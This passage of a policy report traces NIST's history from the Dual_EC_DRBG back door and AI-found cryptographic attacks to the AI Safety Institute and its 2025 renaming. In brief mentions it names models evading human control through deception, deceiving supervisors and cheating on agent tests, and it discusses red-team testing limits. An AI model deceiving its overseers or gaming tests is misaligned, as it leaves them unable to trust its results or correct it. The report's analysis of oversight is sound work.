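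NIST's validation program, which has checked cryptographic products against the agency's standards since 1995, did not catch the problem either, because its tests established whether a product matched the standard, not whether the standard itself was safe. More than 50 validated products contained the generator. That does not mean many people used it, although some versions of a popular software library from the security company RSA used it by default.

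In September 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, alleged that the NSA had planted the back door. NIST told the public to stop using the generator and removed it from a revised draft in April 2014. The allegation remains unproven, but it matters little in judging NIST, which had known of the weakness for years and kept the generator anyway.

### What the outside review changed

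NIST's director asked the agency's advisory committee for a review, and the committee recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and Vint Cerf of Google. Federal rules on advisory bodies barred the experts from writing a joint verdict, so each wrote separately. The committee praised NIST for its openness during the review, and Cerf thought NIST's staff were too hard on themselves.

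Kelsey gives four reasons for the failure. NIST lacked its own specialists in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA's. The small group editing the standard ignored or played down outside criticism. A member of that group championed the generator, and the group also wanted existing products to comply. NIST kept poor records, which made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

The first reason seems the most important, because a better-staffed NIST could have overruled the champion and judged the criticism for itself. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which had often helped. Edward Felten of Princeton, another of the reviewers, cited the Data Encryption Standard's tables and an improvement to a widely used hash function as examples. But the NSA also collects intelligence, and Felten pointed out that the agency can benefit from a weak standard if few others know about the weakness.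 The Visiting Committee said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

NIST (2015) responded with an additional $6 million for cryptographic work. It promised to disclose comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it, and to prefer open competitions where experts had not yet agreed on an approach. It also began revising its written agreement with the NSA. The changes were sensible, but Kelsey doubted that new procedures would be enough to prevent a repeat. He put more hope in independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture. His doubt also applies to AI, since Executive Order 14409 of 2026 involves the NSA in testing frontier models.

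### The elliptic-curve seeds

The scandal revived an older suspicion about a set of elliptic curves that NIST had adopted in 2000 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The NSA had generated the curves by running "seed" numbers through a scrambling function, and it never explained where the seeds came from. If the NSA knew of a rare weakness unknown to others, it could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve. When the reviewers asked in 2014 how many seeds the NSA had tried, NIST could not tell them.

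In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number function that someone had started with the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the curves, goes back to a clock reading on August 16, 1997. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the most popular earlier story, that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's Claude model without mentioning that story, and the model solved it in under half an hour.

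Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program and estimated how many options the NSA would have had if it had tried to cheat. If it could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options. The method that critics had proposed for planting a weak curve needed about a trillion times as many. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, which is still unexplained, but Valsorda's estimate already allows for that.

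A planted weakness in these curves is therefore much less plausible than it was. NIST deserves little of the credit, because it published the standard without recording where the crucial numbers came from, and outsiders had to find the evidence against tampering 26 years later.

### The post-quantum standards

A large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that most of the internet uses, including elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST ran another open international process to find replacements and issued the first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

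AI systems are now among the most productive sources of attacks on such schemes. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The attack is a setback for HAWK, but it shows the value of NIST's process, which leaves candidates open to attack before anyone has to rely on them.

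On November 30 Anthropic published a second result, about the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. But it means that making these schemes bigger would add less security than experts had believed, and the group expects the attack to improve. The group still recommended moving to the new standards and urged NIST to standardize more schemes with different foundations.

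Two days later the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the move, citing discoveries by frontier AI companies about cryptography now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the advisory's text. In *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), eight technology companies backed the government's call to adopt NIST's algorithms. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice result and pose no immediate threat to the public.

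This is reassuring, but outsiders can check less of it than they could of the lattice work. The two companies are withholding their methods, with good reason, since publishing them would help attackers. According to the statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". By that standard, the evidence for the lattice schemes is stronger, because independent experts could read the attack and judge how far it reached.

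### The AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that Congress had ordered two years earlier. Elham Tabassi, a NIST engineer who had worked on fingerprint and face recognition, led the project. NIST developed it as it would a security standard, with public drafts, workshops and comments, but the framework is a guide for organizations and has no test that a model can pass or fail.

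The framework sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers who is responsible, what the organization's policies are and whether staff can raise concerns.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure** means testing and tracking the risks found in that way, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them and preparing for failures.

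A hospital buying software to read X-rays might name a doctor to be responsible for it, list the groups of patients it could fail, measure its missed diagnoses for each group, and have a radiologist check its readings until the figures were good enough. The framework would help the hospital remember these steps, but it would not set a limit on missed diagnoses.

Companies and government agencies adopted the framework partly because it was free and flexible enough to suit almost any business. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, and a 2025 Texas law gave it some legal weight by offering some protection from enforcement to companies that followed it or something comparable. Companies can still ignore the framework if they accept the legal risk.

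Critics object that the framework describes a process without setting limits, and they are right about the text. Under the framework, organizations should stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves what "unacceptable" means. If two developers found the same dangerous ability in their models, one could release its model and the other could withhold it, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

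NIST had good reasons to leave the limits out. No single error limit would suit an X-ray reader, a loan model and a chatbot, and Congress had asked for something voluntary. Deciding how much risk the public should bear is also a political choice, which a measurement agency has no mandate to make. But the public still needs somebody to set the limits. Leaving that choice to each company is hard to defend for frontier models, where one developer's mistake could harm people who never bought its products.

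### What carries over to frontier models

Much of the face recognition method would work for frontier models. A tester can keep its questions secret, give every model the same tools and time, report both kinds of error, and acknowledge the limits of small samples. If a model refuses a dangerous request in all of 300 independent attempts, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that it would comply less than about 1 percent of the time. That could still allow many harmful responses when millions of people use the model.

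Even that claim holds only if the attempts resemble what a determined attacker would do. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the usual score, the share of attacks that succeed, can change from one session to the next and depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose. They also argue that testing must be repeated, especially when developers change a system's structure.

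Face recognition is easier to test than frontier AI because NIST knows who is in each photo, so a match is either right or wrong. No such answer key exists for whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, which has been a problem for the center's own evaluations since 2024. The task of matching a face to a passport also stays the same from year to year, so NIST can compare this year's algorithms with last year's. A hacking exercise that no frontier model can solve in the spring may be trivial by the autumn, and the tester then has to write a harder one, whose results cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

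In the 1990s, researchers used NIST's handwriting samples to make MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits that became one of the most familiar benchmarks in machine learning. MNIST is now too easy to be useful for comparing good models, as Srivastava and colleagues note, and is used mainly for teaching. A benchmark for frontier models may become too easy within months, rather than the years MNIST took.

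Publication, the last step in NIST's usual practice, is also a problem for testing language models, because developers train them on text from the web. Published questions may end up in the next model's training data, perhaps with the answers, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Questions are also harder to keep secret than the photos used to test face recognition. NIST runs face recognition algorithms itself, but if a frontier model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question the tester asks.

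A tester could publish its methods and a few sample questions, keep the actual test questions secret, and let a second laboratory repeat the tests. That would preserve some of the openness that NIST learned to value after Dual_EC_DRBG, but only if the second laboratory also had access to the model.

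## Commerce gets the lead and founds the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to January 2025

On October 30, 2023, nine months after NIST published its risk framework, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department the lead on frontier AI. The order directed NIST to write voluntary guidance for companies. It also directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the developers of the largest models to report to the government.

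### Why so much went to Commerce

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden had to rely on powers in older laws, and Commerce already held some useful ones. NIST had general authority to develop tests, and BIS could demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the military. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), an earlier executive order had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. BIS already used it to survey industries for the Pentagon and other agencies. Probably no other department had both a laboratory for testing commercial software and an office that sent companies compulsory questionnaires.

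The order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework, covering systems that produce text, images and other content, and another companion on developing such systems securely. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). It finished the generative AI companion on time, in July 2024.

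Other departments got smaller shares. The Energy Department was to build its own tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Homeland Security took on much of the work on AI in critical infrastructure. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

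The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to be. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

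A developer cannot apply that definition before training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Biden therefore set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance. Until Commerce chose other conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

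Engineers estimate the operations needed for training with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

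6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (16.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶

A model half that size would need about 33 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the rule counts only those, so a trillion-parameter model of this kind could stay far below the threshold. The rule also works less well for later training in which a model generates many answers and learns from the good ones, because generating answers takes computation too.

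BIS later proposed that companies count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is also the convention behind the 6. A company that counted the pair as one could have trained a model twice as large without reporting it.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about a month.

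Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. One good reason to object is that computing power measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can produce the same dangerous ability with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold will miss those models. A threshold does not have to be very accurate if it only determines who receives a questionnaire, but it would be a much worse basis for deciding which models the public may use.

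### What BIS proposed to collect

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed to make reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had started or planned to start within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop.

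The questions would cover:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about any problems
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

BIS would keep the answers confidential. It expected that zero to 15 companies, all of them large, were above the thresholds, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that would have been about 330 hours each, a small burden for a firm that can afford a training run of this size.

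The legal argument was more strained, because BIS had to connect all its questions to military supply, the subject of the Defense Production Act. It pointed out that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply reliable and secure models. That explains the questions about weights and reliability fairly well, but not why BIS should ask whether a model could copy itself or help terrorists make a biological weapon. BIS justified those questions by arguing that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who used such models. This argument is plausible, since the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, but it is an indirect basis for requiring a safety report.

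The courts never had to judge the rule, because BIS did not finalize it. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Even a final rule would have left a large gap, because neither the order nor the proposed rule required companies to run red-team tests or to let the government run its own. Companies would have had to report any tests they did run, so a company that tested for dangerous abilities would have had more to disclose than one that did not.

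### Founding the institute

A new institute, which the order had not mentioned, was to do the government's own testing. The Commerce Department announced it two days after Biden signed the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to run tests. It would also work with the similar institute Britain was setting up.

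The next day NIST (2023) sought members for a consortium to help develop evaluation methods. More than 200 organizations joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not sign up.

In February 2024 Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, as the institute's director, and Elham Tabassi, who had led the risk framework, as its chief technology officer. In April she added five more people, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The most important for testing was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who was to design and run the tests of frontier models. He had led a team at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments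 of their answers. He had also started a project to test companies' models from outside, which became the nonprofit METR.

In May the institute published its plans, which were large given that it had up to $10 million to get started. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), it would test advanced models for new risks, write guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and do technical research. NIST announced that the institute had also opened a base in the San Francisco area, close to the companies, and intended to bring allied institutes together there later in the year.

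### The dispute over Christiano

In March, before the appointment was public, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. Christiano had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe that could destroy humanity. The employees reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also objected to the hiring process. One source alleged that managers had rushed Christiano through it without telling the staff, and Raimondo herself reportedly chose him.

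The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people they spoke for. Raimondo went ahead despite the reported opposition. In 1953, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce gave way after as many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave over Allen Astin's removal.

The disagreement about NIST's work deserves more attention than the threats. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work Biden had ordered on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he also sympathized with the scientists, saying that NIST had always done methodical, well-grounded measurement and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

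His worry was reasonable. Tests for dangerous abilities have no answer key, as face recognition tests do, so their results depend heavily on the judgment of whoever designs them. The staff therefore had good reason to care who would be in charge, but NIST also had good reason to hire someone who had done the work before. Its failure with Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with the possible back door, had come largely from a lack of in-house experts. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, whose models he would now test, and that was a more ordinary conflict of interest than his philosophy.

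In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had also complained that NIST was planning research grants for the institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. NIST usually relies on an open process to avoid suspicion, so skipping an announced competition was a poor way to save time.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

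For its first ten months, the institute had no formal arrangement to see companies' models before their public release. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said in April 2024 that many companies were waiting for the American and British institutes to agree on common procedures. On August 29, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind between the US government and industry.

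Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for giving the institute access to its major new models before and after release. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) adds that the institute and each company would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. Access after release is useful because users discover ways around safeguards and developers keep updating their models.

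The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A company could withhold a model, share it only a few days before launch, refuse to provide a version without safeguards, or release the model regardless of what the testers found. The institute could offer advice and complain if a company stopped cooperating.

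The companies had reasons to sign besides a belief in testing. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly. A company that already works with a federal tester can argue more easily that a state need not impose stricter rules. If avoiding state rules had been their only motive, the companies might have lost interest after California's governor vetoed the bill in September, but they stayed involved, and the institute tested a model from each before the end of the year. That is encouraging, but it was an easy trial of the agreements because neither company had to give up a release it wanted.

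### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

By the autumn several agencies were interested in testing models, and companies needed to know which one to deal with. On October 24, 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* put Commerce in charge of unclassified tests and assigned classified ones to agencies with secret knowledge.

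| Agency | Risks to test for | Classified? | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own | No | Pursue tests of at least two models before release, within 180 days |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Cyberattacks | Yes | Be able to test quickly, within 120 days |
| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Both | Seek to be able to test quickly, within 120 days |

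The Energy Department got responsibility for testing nuclear risks because a serious test requires secrets the department already holds. To judge whether a model's advice on weapon design is correct, testers must know the correct answer, and even their questions may reveal secret information. The memorandum also provided for the department to test models after fine-tuning, further training that can bring out abilities not apparent in the finished product. Classified testing for chemical and biological threats was less advanced, and the institute, the Energy Department and Homeland Security were to write a plan for it within 210 days.

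The institute was to connect these efforts and serve as the government's main contact for developers. If any agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the company and recommend what to do. Other agencies had to send it their test results within 30 days. At least once a year, the institute would report to the president on what the tests had found and whether the methods were good enough. Each agency, not the institute, would decide whether to use a model for its own national security work.

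This division was sensible but weak in cybersecurity, where both Commerce and the NSA would test models. The NSA could test a model on techniques and targets that the institute would never see. Classification rules limited the duty to share results, so the institute might receive a conclusion without the evidence for it. NIST had been in much the same position with the NSA's advice on cryptography. The memorandum made the institute responsible for explaining other agencies' findings to companies but did not ensure that its staff could check those findings.

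The tests, including the classified ones, also remained voluntary. The 120-day deadlines for the NSA and the Energy Department fell in late February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to put the memorandum into practice. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

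Members would develop new tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, and lend each other experts and equipment. The subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. For the institute, a small office at NIST, this was an inexpensive way to get knowledge it could not have hired. It could hardly employ its own nuclear weapons designers, for example, but it could ask the Energy Department's laboratories to help write a test.

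The taskforce continued after the administration that created it left office, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. This growth is some evidence that other agencies found it useful, though it does not show how much testing they did together. The institute also had limited power as chair, since it could bring the NSA to a meeting but the NSA decided what to share.

### The case for a civilian host, and the case against

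A developer that gives outsiders an unreleased model exposes its most valuable secret. Supporters of giving NIST the lead expected companies to trust an agency that could not punish them and had no spies who might want to use what they learned. The August agreements support this argument, but they covered only two companies. Both already favored some outside testing, so the agreements provide little evidence of what a reluctant company would do.

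Openness was another advantage. An unclassified institute can publish its methods, invite criticism from universities and work with a consortium of 200 organizations. Outsiders can then find mistakes, as they did in NIST's cryptography. Much of this would be impossible at the NSA. But a detailed public account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, so even a civilian tester has to withhold some of its best evidence.

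Allied cooperation was the strongest of these arguments. Raimondo wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", as the Department of Commerce quoted her in May 2024. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to carry out at least one joint test, and in November the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco. The network's members included Japan, South Korea and Kenya. The NSA has close ties to a few allies, especially Britain, but it would have been an awkward host for such a broad scientific network.

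However, the institute could not compel companies to submit their models for testing. Voluntary testing is likely to reach careless developers last, if at all, and it was not reassuring that xAI, which was building its own large models, did not join even the consortium. BIS, also part of Commerce, may have had some of the missing authority under the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to inspect companies' "premises or property" as well as their records. Whether that power covers testing a model is an open legal question, and Biden did not try to use it that way. BIS could therefore require companies to file reports but had no plan to test their models, and the testing NIST planned depended on companies volunteering.

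It was reasonable to delay compulsory testing because in 2024 nobody had a test of dangerous abilities reliable enough to justify holding up a product. A compulsory test that measured the wrong thing would have been worse than a voluntary one that engineers could keep improving. But Mark and Scher warn that responding to advanced AI only after a disaster may be too late. They note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. Both points can be true, which suggests that Congress should have started on the law while the institute was still working on the tests.

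The institute had no statute, so a later Secretary could rename it, change its work or close it without asking Congress. Compulsory reporting was also vulnerable because it depended on an executive order that the next president could revoke on his first day. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order and outlasted it.

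## The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending Biden's plan for mandatory reporting. The AI Safety Institute survived because the order had not created it, but its future was unclear until June. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which led to the AI Action Plan that July, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains.

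### Departures and cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on February 5, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported. The US delegation to an AI summit in Paris that month included none of the institute's staff, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

On February 19, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire as many as 500 probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year and easier to dismiss. The institute was only 15 months old, so it probably had a disproportionate number of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) expected the cuts to gut the institute, and Fortune called it "effectively done for".

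Both were wrong, at least about the first round of cuts, in which NIST fired 73 probationary employees in early March. Of these, 42 worked in the offices running the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). FDD's *Cutting NIST’s Workforce Threatens American Tech Innovation and Leadership* (2025) reports that on April 2, 21 Democratic lawmakers urged the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to halt the remaining cuts.

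NIST lost far more people through departures. That spring about a dozen senior cybersecurity officials were leaving, according to a Cybersecurity Dive report summarized by Fierce Sensors. They included Matthew Scholl, who headed the division that writes cryptographic standards, and Tim Hall, who ran its testing and validation group. By the end of the year more than 700 people had left and NIST had shrunk by 17 percent, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 80 had taken the administration's offer of several months' pay to resign, and federal personnel data show no formal layoffs at NIST. A hiring freeze made those who left hard to replace.

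NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory validates the encryption products that federal agencies buy, and its 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days. David Hawes, who manages the program, said it had shortened the queue "in spite of the loss". The departures also hurt the testing center, because it relies on the laboratory for help with guidelines and standards. The figures do not show how many of the center's own testers left.

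### The old mission and the new

On June 3 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement (Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard, pointed out the contradiction a day later. The complaint also had little to do with the institute, because it had never had the power to limit innovators.

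The institute's old duties come from its founding announcement, its early plans, and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces. Lutnick's statement lists six new duties, some of which combine several jobs.

| Duty | Institute, 2023–24 | Center, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Government's main contact, to arrange voluntary testing | Industry's main contact, for testing and joint research | Kept, with a new purpose |
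| Unclassified testing | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary, with no stage specified | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Test for them | Test for them as "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Models acting on their own | Test for it | No mention | Dropped |
| Civil rights, privacy, bias and free expression | Test where appropriate | No mention | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Help develop standards for authenticating it | No mention | Dropped |
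| Guidelines | Assessing and reducing risks | Measuring and improving security, and helping industry write voluntary standards | Kept, with more weight on security |
| Other federal agencies | Share tests and expertise | Develop and run evaluations together | Kept |
| Foreign models | No separate duty | Assess their abilities, use, back doors and political influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with allied institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards | Added, in place of cooperation |

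Biden's memorandum had already made the institute industry's main contact. Lutnick kept that role for the center but changed its purpose from arranging tests of "safety, security, and trustworthiness" to helping with "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI.

The most serious omission is the testing of models that act on their own. Cybersecurity tests cover part of this, because evaluators check whether a model can carry out an attack without help, but they do not cover whether a model would deceive its supervisors. The omission has not kept the center from the subject. The words "such as" before the three named risks leave room for others, and the center's research blog has discussed models that cheat on tests of AI agents, according to NIST. But a director with little money will usually fund the named duties first.

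The civil rights duties had begun to disappear before June. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, describes how NIST's new terms for scientists working with the institute removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Neither fairness nor ideological bias has an agreed definition, so a measurement agency has to make political choices to work on either, and replacing one with the other did not make the work more objective.

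Assessing foreign models was a sensible addition. American companies and agencies may use Chinese models without knowing what is in them. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so the center can download them and test them for as long as it likes without the developer's permission. It can't do this with the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

In November 2026, after the center had dropped its second name, NIST's page for it still listed all six of these duties, with "SI" in place of "AI".

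### What the Action Plan asked for

On July 23 the White House published the AI Action Plan, whose text appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

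Seventeen of the plan's 103 recommendations name the center, although one of them appears twice, word for word. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the recommendations are advice to agencies and not legally binding.

The table lists the 16 separate tasks. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an August 2026 audit of the plan, describes most of the products. Two more appear in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, about an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, and in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The entries for the recruiting page and the testing before release come from NIST. A dash means none of these sources describes a product.

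| Task | Center's role | Visible product |
|---|---|---|
| Test Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Leads | Published evaluations, including of DeepSeek |
| Test frontier models for national security risks, with their developers | Leads | Voluntary agreements and testing before release |
| Assess foreign models for back doors and influence, and compare them with American ones | Leads | Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
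| Hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year | Hosts | – |
| Help federal agencies run their own evaluations | Shares | Agreement with GSA |
| Build and update national security tests | Shares | Scale's chemistry benchmark |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Shares | Recruiting page, December 2025 |
| Write standards for high-security AI data centers | Shares | NIST draft on threats and security gaps |
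| Bring AI into standards for incident response teams | Shares | – |
| Run a hackathon to find flaws in AI systems | Shares | – |
| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Shares | – |
| Help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders | Shares | – |
| Research how models work inside and how to control them, with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | Supports | – |
| Set up a center where companies share warnings of AI security threats | Supports | – |
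| Write the intelligence agencies' standard for AI assurance | Advises | – |
| Advise officials who respond to cyber incidents | Advises | – |

Some of the gaps in the public record may reflect classified work, especially on foreign projects. Still, CAISI has delivered most on tasks it can complete by publishing a document. The Wilson Center found the same pattern across the whole plan. It counted seven recommendations that had produced a completed public output, 54 that agencies had partly carried out, nine in progress and 33 that it could not verify. It also found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's evaluations when they buy software or protect infrastructure, and even excellent evaluations do little for national security if nobody uses them.

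Lack of money explains many of the other blanks. IFP estimates the center had about $15 million for fiscal 2026 and would need $84 million a year to do everything in the plan. Even a reduced center costing $26 million could not work with DARPA, run hackathons, bring AI into incident response standards or help companies protect their secrets. The $84 million estimate may be too low, because IFP assumes the center's tests could run for many years without major updates, which is unlikely for frontier models.

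### Continuity or demotion

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the June announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that Congress still had to give the center enough resources and authority. A month later, Carvao argued that the renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

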